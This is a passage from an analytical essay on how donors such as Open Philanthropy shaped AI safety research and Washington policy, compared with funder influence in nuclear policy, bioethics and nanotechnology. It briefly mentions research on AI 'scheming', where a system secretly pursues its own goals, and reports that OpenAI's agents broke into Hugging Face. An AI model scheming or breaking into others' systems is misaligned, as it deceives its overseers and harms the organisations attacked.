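Open Philanthropy's 2023 prizes are weaker evidence about criticism of the funder itself. Open Philanthropy chose the questions and judged the answers, and it asked about probabilities that it already needed to estimate. Cremer and Kemp asked who should make such decisions, and Cremer wanted the large funding bodies broken up. Researchers also need a salary for years, which a one-time prize does not provide. Cremer and Kemp calculated that Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on AI risks by December 2021. The 2023 prizes came to about 0.1% of that, so few people could have planned a career around winning them. A better test would be whether the funder gave long-term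 support to people who kept criticizing it.

### A study of the community's habits

In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the field produces agreement, rather than who had suppressed whom. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what it knows. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, a method in which researchers closely observe a community's practices instead of testing a hypothesis with numbers.

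The study covers four channels, which Princeton CITP, the center where the group worked, lists in its summary of the project:

| Channel | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Web forums and career advice | Draws in newcomers and directs them toward jobs in the field |
| Forecasting | Produces dates and probabilities that others can cite |
| Research papers | Turns the community's concerns into technical problems |
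| Prize competitions | Pays people, including outsiders, to work on those problems |

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these channels reinforce one another. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models in order to reduce the risk from AI. The same community supplies the student's reading, friends and career, so the student has few occasions to develop doubts that anyone would have to silence.

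Grants can draw researchers into a field without making the funder's connections obvious. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that her group began the study because of the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried had set up in 2022. She said some computer science professors used its grants to take a semester off from teaching and thought of the money as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". She also said that she and colleagues had seen forum users suggest hiding a project's connection to effective altruism. She gave no figures for how common this was.

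*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also concludes from the study that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its closeness creates a risk of monoculture. Reliance on reputation could deter critics even if every funder tolerated criticism, because researchers who lose the community's trust may find that nobody reads their next paper, even if they can still apply for grants elsewhere.

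The study has clear limits as evidence for a chilling effect. It describes one community and deliberately leaves out comparable ones, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields, many of which have their own forums, prizes and student clubs. It also wasn't designed to measure missing criticism. Ahmed is not a neutral observer, having told Hendrix that policymakers were giving in to a "manufactured urgency" about AI safety. Later writers have sometimes cited the study for more than it measured. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* credits it with describing a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking, but a close description of a community can't show how much that community influences policy.

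Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, told Hendrix that they had collected papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers in computing had objected that some of the papers seemed too negative about the community. Cremer and Kemp heard much the same objection from effective altruists. Mainstream computer science has many funders and thousands of reviewers, so at least some of the hostility that critics meet in AI safety probably comes from ordinary group loyalty, which more funders would not fix.

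### Monoculture and the distance from universities

The charge of near-monoculture is that the field was narrow, which could be true even if no one was afraid to criticize its funders. Shortly after the British government put £100 million into a new AI taskforce, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in *Science* that the field's mainly technical agenda was inadequate just as governments were turning to it for answers. *AI safety on whose terms?* concludes that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them, can limit the dangers.

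Whether the claim is true depends partly on who counts as part of the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad definition that includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, people who study biased algorithms are AI safety researchers, and researchers in the field disagree widely about which harms matter. If the field includes only people who fear a catastrophe from future systems, its members will agree that the fear is reasonable because the definition excludes anyone who doesn't share it.

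In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) argued that the community is not insular because it includes people from many countries and professions, some of whom would lose money if governments regulated AI heavily. But he counted almost anyone with serious concerns as a member, including some people who had never called themselves members. This variety also adds little independent evidence if the members all learned about AI risk from the same few books.

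The debate turned to universities in late 2025, when Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argued that the field had lost outside scrutiny by building its own system of training, funding and publishing. This matters for the chilling effect because a tenured professor can criticize a donor without risking a salary. The article reported that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had spent more than $205 million on groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It also described friendships, romances and a marriage connecting funders, researchers and AI companies.

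The article's best example of the harm is research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. A group of researchers worried that people studying scheming might repeat the mistake of scientists who tried to teach apes language about 50 years ago and saw what they hoped to see. Most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that very powerful AI was near. The critics took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

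Defenders answer that academia is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. These are good reasons to publish quickly online, but they don't explain why researchers couldn't later send the work to reviewers they didn't know. When the computer scientist David Krueger asked colleagues outside academia why they avoided its journals and conferences, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

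The clearest case of suppression in the article was at a company, OpenAI. A former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If these accounts are right, commercial pressure was holding back alarming results, the opposite of the bias critics expect from donors who fear AI.

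The article is also evidence against the claim it supports. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, and it was paying for an outlet that criticized its influence on the field. Open conflict among safety researchers is further evidence against the claim. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model, "misguided". He blamed it partly on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. His criticism supports the claim that funders influence which research is popular, but he was willing to make it publicly.

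One of Cremer and Kemp's complaints is now much weaker. In 2021 they wrote that scholars of existential risk treated stopping a dangerous technology as infeasible or undesirable. By the time of the protest outside Anthropic in November 2026, people in the safety movement were openly calling for bans. Rapid progress in AI probably did more to change their minds than any critique, but dependence on a few donors had not kept the idea of a ban out of the field.

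## Fellowships and think-tank grants in Washington

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that advises the US government on AI and other new technologies. The grant was more than eight times AI Impacts' estimate of what the whole AI safety field spent in 2016.

Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected demands for government action to grow as AI improved, and it thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, expressed the same view. Open Philanthropy disclosed in a footnote that it had paid for outreach about the report.

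The CSET grant resembled earlier grants in some ways. Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run MIRI, investigated it for Open Philanthropy. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had led the US intelligence community's research agency, and Open Philanthropy liked that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. But most of the founding team came from universities, the Pentagon, the CIA and other parts of government, so CSET was much less insular than MIRI had been.

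Open Philanthropy listed as a risk that CSET might draw attention to AI and so lead to heavy regulation, which it worried "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". This suggests that Open Philanthropy was not trying to frighten Washington into regulating AI.

Open Philanthropy also said that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million. That grant and a smaller one from January 2021 brought its total funding for CSET to $101.9 million. CSET had other donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, which gave $3 million in 2022, but it depended overwhelmingly on Open Philanthropy.

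Matheny hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy at the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his White House work. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Critics saw a conflict of interest because Moskovitz, CSET's main donor, had invested in Anthropic.

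Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner itself cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them. That makes it unlikely that anyone told Buchanan what to think, but such support also creates a selection effect, because CSET's funding made its staff easier to find when the White House looked for experts.

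### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew out of CSET. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped launch CSET and had briefly been a contractor at OpenAI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting technical experts who wanted to work on policy but had no way to enter the field. Open Philanthropy incubated his fellowship program and paid almost $3 million for its first class in 2022. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, talk to possible host offices, and then spend a year or two working for one that wants them. Horizon funds the placement, and most fellows earn a base salary of $105,000.

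In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two committees involved in writing AI rules.

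Critics allege that people paid by a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic were helping write the rules for those companies. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this "a conflict of interest" in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Critics cited by Politico also feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules restricting technology companies.

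Horizon responds that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets the host office decide what a fellow works on. Zwetsloot said that Horizon turns down donors who want to influence particular policies, and that former employees of AI companies are sometimes quite critical of those companies.

The placements partly support Horizon. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. One fellow helped run a federal program that distributed free COVID tests. But two of the fellows Horizon profiled had worked on export controls, which many effective altruists favor. A program can also attract people who share its donors' concerns without asking applicants what they believe. Nobody has published a study comparing the fellows'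 views with those of other technical staff in Congress, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Horizon also says that it has many donors from across the ideological spectrum. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles grant records, lists four gifts for 2023, with $11.8 million, or 99% of the total, coming from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. A fellow who hopes to stay in AI policy afterwards therefore has some reason to care what Good Ventures thinks, even if Horizon never mentions the foundation's views.

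Other funders have used the same methods. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google with large investments in AI, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Congress also created much of the demand for outside experts by closing its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. The office cost $22 million a year at the time, and a modern equivalent might cost $100 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks the fellowships are broadly good, asked Transformer why Congress relies on private money for experts it could hire itself.

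### RAND and the executive order

After leaving the White House in 2022, Matheny became chief executive of RAND, a large think tank that does research for the federal government. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. Five more gifts, including $14 million from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity, brought the total to at least $46 million. Matheny could spend all seven gifts at his discretion. He used much of the money for technology policy training and research, but Open Philanthropy was backing his judgment more than any particular study.

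Matheny was also one of the first five trustees named in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* in September 2023. At the time, the trust could choose only some of Anthropic's directors. The next month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of powerful models to report on their training and safety tests.

Politico reported in December that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section with those requirements. A RAND spokesman said the organization had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) also quotes him as saying that RAND exists to research important topics and share what it finds.

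For at least several weeks, Matheny helped oversee Anthropic while RAND, the think tank he ran, advised on rules for the company. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* notes that he left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Leaving was sensible, but Biden had already signed the order. Matheny could have stayed out of RAND's work on the order or waited to join the trust.

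In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz argued that the order would protect established AI companies from competition, and pointed out that it contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress that September. This suggests that RAND had real influence, but also that it had stated its aims in public before the order appeared. Cruz also wrongly described Matheny as a current trustee, nine months after Matheny had left, and Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies.

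The critics in Politico's reporting worried that the network's money would spare companies from regulation, while Cruz thought it had produced far too much regulation. Both could be right if the rules were burdensome but large companies could bear them more easily than small ones. However, the reporting requirements also applied to Anthropic, and nobody has shown that RAND's staff wrote them to help Anthropic.

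### Whether donors manufactured the concern

Some critics go further and suggest that donors created the alarm about AI. Shazeda Ahmed's charge of "manufactured urgency" suggests this, as does a February 2024 Politico headline about "AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires". The critics have a good case that donors paid for institutions, careers and access that the subject would otherwise have lacked. Without that money, fewer people in Washington would have been ready to explain catastrophic risk when politicians became interested.

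The release of ChatGPT, rather than grants, probably made politicians interested in AI. The grants more likely affected whose advice they heard. Open Philanthropy committed its $101.9 million to CSET between 2019 and 2021, but Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* reports that the number of lobbyists working on AI stayed flat from 2020 through 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Lobbying is only a rough measure of politicians' interest, but if grants had created that interest, lobbying should have started to grow earlier.

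AI Impacts' 2023 survey showed that many people the network did not employ are also worried, although some may have picked up the idea from the network's books.

Politicians' warnings about AI are less independent evidence, because grantees had advised some of them for years. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a group of House members from both parties urged their leaders to respond to "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, which gave Congress a reason for alarm that didn't come from donors.

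The AI industry also spends far more than the network to influence policy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimates what Washington lobbyists earned from AI-related work. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* covers eleven large companies and their trade associations. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) covers political donations by AI companies, their leaders and investors.

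| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures grants to CSET, Horizon and RAND, without biosecurity | 2019–2025 | At least $149 million |
| Lobbying on AI (Bloomberg Government) | 2025 | Almost $130 million |
| Lobbying by large technology companies and trade groups, on all issues (Issue One) | January–June 2026 | $41.8 million |
| Industry donations to political groups (Campaign Legal Center) | Before the 2026 midterms | Over $180 million |

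The grants average about $21 million a year, and lobbyists earned roughly six times as much from AI in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out the network's grants to other policy groups, and because think-tank budgets also pay for a lot of research unrelated to catastrophe.

The industry's money was not all on one side, as Anthropic sometimes wants stricter rules than its competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic spent $2.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026) and $3.17 million in the second (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, more than the two companies' total for the half-year (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Supporters of regulation also run political campaigns,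 such as a $15 million effort to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

The industry's current spending is also a poor guide to earlier years. Issue One notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had no federal lobbyists as recently as 2022. CSET was founded when few others were paying for full-time advice on AI, and each dollar of its early funding probably bought more influence than a dollar would today.

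### What the funder says it supports

The head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking answered some of the criticism in late 2024. He wrote that its AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies and mostly funded training and basic research by people who often disagreed with each other, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. He thought AI companies' precautions were inadequate and wanted substantial regulation. He added that grantees regularly proposed rules that nearly all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose.

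That was a firmer position than Open Philanthropy had taken in 2019, when it worried that regulation might come too early. Its main donors had since invested in Anthropic, so their stake evidently had not made the staff less willing to support regulating AI companies. The stake might still have affected which kinds of regulation the staff preferred.

He also warned applicants not to read too much into a rejection, because most of the guesses he had heard about the reasons were wrong. Open Philanthropy recommended grants, but Good Ventures and other donors decided whether to fund them. Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy work, although Open Philanthropy recommended such projects to other donors. Good Ventures could therefore turn down a conservative group even if Open Philanthropy's staff admired its work.

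Another participant in the discussion thought this made rejections easy to misread. He argued that until about 2023, Good Ventures had accepted nearly everything Open Philanthropy recommended, so applicants had learned to treat a rejection as the staff's verdict on their work. He estimated that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. The head of AI governance disputed that figure, particularly for his own team. The participant also guessed that publicly criticizing Good Ventures could hurt an applicant's chances. Applicants have little way to check, because the published grants database doesn't show which proposals Good Ventures rejected.

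## Other fields built by donors and advocates

Other donors paid for experts on nuclear weapons long before Open Philanthropy paid for AI experts in Washington. Philanthropists and campaigners also helped to build bioethics, molecular nanotechnology and the study of nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities filled the upper atmosphere. These four fields had different backers and very different outcomes. Comparing them with AI safety helps to separate the effects of overlap between funders, researchers and advocates from the problems common to young fields.

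### Who pays for nuclear expertise

Campos and Schiff suggest that nuclear safety is among the communities AI safety most resembles, because experts led both and neither grew out of a mass movement. In *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris studied where nuclear experts get their money. They started with the top 40 foreign policy and top 40 defense think tanks in a 2017 world ranking, which came to 53 because many appeared on both lists. They then dropped seven that published too little about their funding and one that dealt only with corruption and financial transparency.

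They searched the donor lists of the remaining 45 think tanks for companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems and for 39 governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, with their own weapons or an ally's. They report that every think tank had taken money from at least one of these two groups. Companies had given to 58% of the think tanks, governments to 91%, and both to 56%. These percentages account for only about 42 of the 45 (26 + 41 − 25). The other three may be among the nine that belonged to such governments or had formal ties to them.

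The finding is less striking than it sounds, because the 39 governments include every member of NATO at the time, so a small grant from the Dutch foreign ministry would count. But some of the sums were large. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, the top-ranked defense think tank, disclosed at least $1.57 million from 11 weapons contractors in a single year. RAND received over $250 million from the US government in 2018, more than five times the total gifts that Jason Matheny later had to spend there at his discretion.

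Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants for donors. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. One, when asked about avoiding topics that donors or managers would dislike, answered "all the time". Another said a director had canceled a research project under pressure from its main funder. A third had worked at a think tank that closed after a government suddenly withdrew its grant, which the analyst blamed on the think tank's criticism of nuclear deterrence.

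The grant managers' testimony is especially valuable because some of them confirmed that they used funding to discourage dissent in the nuclear field. One, who worked for a weapons contractor, hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting the company's interests. Another, who had worked for a foreign ministry, described the power to refuse future grants as its main deterrent against disloyalty. Cremer and Kemp, by contrast, could show only that some scholars feared their funders, not that the fear was justified.

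Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that direct censorship was rare and self-censorship common, but that donors had the most influence by choosing whom to fund. An analyst who sincerely believes in deterrence has no need to self-censor and is also more likely to get a grant. The same selection effect operates in AI safety.

The study's design cannot prove that money changed the field's conclusions. Every think tank in the sample took such money, so there was no comparison group without it. Few published exact amounts, and a donation to a think tank may never have reached its nuclear analysts. The interviewees were not a representative sample, because some of them suggested others. A stronger study would follow think tanks as they gained or lost a donor and check whether their publications changed. Egeland and Pelopidas acknowledged much of this and claimed only to have made it plausible that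 money had this effect. In a shorter article, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, they added that they value and rely on the work of many of these think tanks.

Their own research program refuses money from both the nuclear weapons industry and antinuclear activists, and the European Research Council paid for the study, so they had no obvious financial interest in the result. They did have an intellectual interest, since they believe that the field neglects disarmament. Someone with that belief may attribute widespread support for deterrence to funding when many analysts have simply found the arguments convincing.

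According to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America*, more than a third of the top US foreign policy think tanks reveal nothing about their donors. Its database records $1.5 billion from the US government, $110 million from foreign governments and $35 million from Pentagon contractors. The contractors gave only about 2% of this total, so government funding is probably a greater concern for the think tanks' independence than funding from arms companies. The Quincy Institute is itself an advocacy group that wants fewer American wars.

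### Foundations that wanted arms control

Open Philanthropy gave money because it feared a technology, so the large foundations that supported arms control are a better analogy for it than weapons contractors. Critics have accused those foundations of narrowing the field too.

Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka, whose hypothesis Egeland and Pelopidas were testing, wrote about a "nonproliferation complex" of government agencies, think tanks and university programs that try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Western governments and foundations support it. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and countries that had them promised to work toward disarmament. When the treaty was due to expire in 1995, leading figures in the complex supported extending it forever, although threatening to let it lapse might have pressured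 the nuclear powers to disarm.

Craig and Ruzicka's explanation was that organizations built around the treaty would have lost their purpose and funding without it. They argued that institutions which accept the prevailing view "enjoy funding, political support, and 'policy relevance'", while others do not. But this shows only that the organizations had something to gain. Someone who expected a dozen more countries to build nuclear weapons if the treaty lapsed would have supported the extension even with no funding at stake.

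Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, provides more direct evidence about foundations in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* (2025). He describes how the Ford Foundation began supporting university centers for arms control in 1973. Its president, McGeorge Bundy, had been a dean at Harvard. According to a story told there, Bundy and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty sketched the plan on a napkin over a pitcher of martinis. Bundy bypassed the foundation's usual procedures. Harvard got $3 million of the $4.5 million that Ford's board set aside, and Doty ran the new center.

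This relationship was at least as close as any that Karnofsky defended in his essay on hits-based giving. If the aim was to train experts, it also worked, since more than 400 research fellows passed through the center over the next 25 years. Unlike MIRI, the center belonged to a university that had many other sources of income, and another family later endowed it.

Advocates in this field sometimes produced research that their opponents trusted. Cornell's Peace Studies Program, which got $400,000 from Ford, had begun with a study of civilian casualties from American bombing in Indochina. Opponents of the war conducted the study, but they used open sources that anyone could check, and US military academies later assigned the resulting book. In the 1980s the MacArthur Foundation supported physicists who combined research on nuclear weapons with activism. Some of them criticized President Reagan's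 planned missile shield as technically unworkable, a claim other physicists could judge for themselves. By 1987 more than half of the physicists in the country's top 20 departments had pledged not to work on the shield.

MacArthur's support had limits. In 2015 Judith Reppy of Cornell and Catherine Kelleher applied for money to continue a project on eliminating nuclear weapons. The foundation's staff told them to change the subject from disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". When MacArthur later funded a fresh look at nuclear deterrence, it gave the work to a Harvard project that had already received about $20 million from the foundation and had worked mainly within traditional deterrence theory. This account comes from Reppy's colleague Evangelista, who is not a neutral witness, but it shows how a donor who fears a weapon can still discourage the most radical proposals for getting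 rid of it. Cremer and Kemp made a similar complaint about AI.

### When the large foundations left

Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, reports that the W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations stopped funding work on the risks of nuclear weapons in the 1990s because they saw few chances to change policy, and that the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations stopped more recently for lack of measurable progress.

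MacArthur's departure from nuclear funding was the most disruptive. Between 2015 and 2020 it spent $100 million on a "Big Bet" on nuclear problems. Its own evaluation found that the numbers of nuclear weapons and nuclear-armed countries had hardly changed, and that international controls had weakened considerably. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would stop making nuclear grants in 2023. Writing for the foundation in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater explain that they could see no way to reach its ambitious goals in the time available.

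Few funders are this frank about failure. But the test was harsh on the researchers, because good research on nuclear war can't make Russia and the United States cooperate. If Open Philanthropy judged AI safety this way, it might drop useful research because companies ignored it, or credit poor research because no catastrophe had happened yet.

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur provided about $15 million, or 32%. MacArthur estimated its own share at about 45%, so the definitions probably differ. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had worked with MacArthur for more than two decades, and its director appealed to supporters for help (Tierney, 2021, *'A big blow'*).

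Before MacArthur's last grants had run out, Toma predicted with "very high confidence" that experts would leave the field in large numbers, perhaps for good. The expected loss of money was smaller than the headlines implied. Longview Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism, planned to spend about $10 million a year on nuclear security, which would leave a gap of about $5 million. Longview had hired Carl Robichaud, who used to run nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation, the field's other large foundation.

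Longview's arrival kept some experts employed, but it also gave a new donor the chance to set the agenda. Toma, whose report had some funding from a group that promotes long-term philanthropy, told donors they could now cheaply reshape the field to focus more on global catastrophe. She also warned that funders sometimes keep favorite grantees on "philanthropic life-support" out of ego, habit or loyalty to particular experts. Donors had kept the Singularity Institute going through years of bad management for similar reasons.

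Onderco's Carnegie-funded project included interviews with more than 40 people about what civil society had achieved. His answer on whether it had directly reduced the risk that someone uses a nuclear weapon was "not really". He was more positive about new voices and partnerships, as were several funders who were frustrated that they hadn't changed policy. Those achievements may be real, but almost any well-funded field can claim them, so donors who settle for such goals lose one of the few ways of noticing that a program has failed.

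### Bioethics

Philanthropists had much more success with bioethics. The account of its growth that is best known in the AI safety network comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to repeat such successes. In that account, Muehlhauser (2017) investigated how donors had built earlier fields, favoring cases that resembled research on AI risk as it stood in 2016. His main finding was that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centers, often work.

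This was convenient for an organization that was about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on those methods. Muehlhauser also preferred cases with good written histories, which probably excluded many now-forgotten fields that donors had tried to build. He acknowledged that bioethics was the only case he had examined fairly thoroughly, and he warned that even this account might be substantially wrong.

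By his account, American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics but gave the subject little attention. From the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took up those questions full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation gave early support to the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the second, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Bioethicists were therefore available when courts and government commissions needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s.

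Muehlhauser estimated that $10 million to $20 million from philanthropists and other early funders played a major role in transforming medical ethics. If he meant dollars of the time, that was very roughly $50 million to $100 million in 2017 dollars, about what Open Philanthropy later gave CSET. CSET's founders similarly planned to train experts before the government asked for them.

Historians support part of this account. Muehlhauser relied heavily on Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics, who blamed the American Medical Association. From 1903 until the 1970s, the association left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience, so it had no authoritative guidance to offer when the public wanted answers. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did, and they taught from textbooks by bioethicists.

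However, Baker's evidence suggests that the government deserves at least as much credit as the foundations, and Muehlhauser himself wrote that the early funders "got lucky". In 1983 only 4.3% of the larger hospitals surveyed had ethics committees. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set them up and published a model law. Two years later, 60% had one. The foundations had helped to train the experts, but public bodies created most of the demand for them.

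Other historians complicate the idea that doctors simply abandoned the subject. David Rothman's *Strangers at the Bedside* (1991) gives a central role to Henry Beecher, a Harvard anesthesiologist who exposed 22 ethically dubious studies in 1966, so the revolt against doctors' authority began partly among doctors. Duncan Wilson's *The Making of British Bioethics* (2014) describes a similar shift toward outsiders in Britain during the 1980s, although Baker had contrasted America with Europe, where he thought organized medicine had kept control. The British government chose a philosopher, Mary Warnock, to lead its inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research. Since the shift happened in both countries, neither a silent medical association nor a few American foundations can fully explain it.

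The donors had no product to sell, and doctors, judges and legislators could challenge the bioethicists' claims. Even so, the choice of early experts had lasting effects. Muehlhauser reports that the first bioethicists were more religious than doctors and more cautious about new treatments, and that the laws they influenced still matter, although the field has since become more diverse. People who get funding first can shape the rules before their critics organize. Whether those rules are good is a moral question, so the field's growth is not evidence that its early conclusions were right.

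### Molecular nanotechnology

Experts in neighboring fields never accepted molecular nanotechnology. Its founder, the engineer Eric Drexler, proposed tiny machines called assemblers that would build objects by placing atoms and molecules precisely. He also warned that self-copying machines might get out of control. His book for general readers, *Engines of Creation*, came out in 1986, six years before his detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*.

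Muehlhauser thought Drexler and his supporters had hurt the field by attracting a lot of press before they had done much technical work, and by speaking dismissively of neighboring sciences. Chemists resented the attention and wrongly suspected that money came with it. Philanthropists kept the field alive, but it remained small. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Drexler in favor of more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

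President Clinton announced that initiative in 2000, and President George W. Bush signed a law in 2003 that made the program permanent. Muehlhauser mistakenly dates the initiative to 2003 and credits it to Bush, but this doesn't affect the argument much. A more serious weakness is that he discusses nanotechnology together with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. His detailed examples of scientists shutting out a rival group all concern cryonics and come from an account by one of its supporters.

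Other records do confirm that leading chemists were hostile. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that his design did not need such fingers. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and his supporters of frightening children. The historian Patrick McCray gives popular outreach more credit than Muehlhauser does. In *The Visioneers* (2013), he describes how Drexler's vision helped create the excitement about nanotechnology that later benefited more conventional researchers.

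It is therefore hard to say whether rudeness or unsound science held the field back. Muehlhauser accepted that doubts about whether assemblers could work might be the whole explanation. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such machines would be able to do, and recommended experiments. A working assembler would have ended the argument, but nobody has built one.

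Muehlhauser had good reason to notice this pattern, because he had once run MIRI, which had made the same mistakes. Drexler later worked at FHI. AI safety avoided nanotechnology's fate partly because FLI courted mainstream computer scientists and gave many of them grants. It also helped that AI kept improving, which made worries about powerful systems easier to take seriously, whatever people thought of MIRI.

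### Nuclear winter

The scientists who warned of nuclear winter also went to the public early, but other researchers could test many of their claims. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from fires in a nuclear war could block sunlight. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then calculated how far temperatures might fall. Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell, was a famous television presenter and a prominent critic of the arms race.

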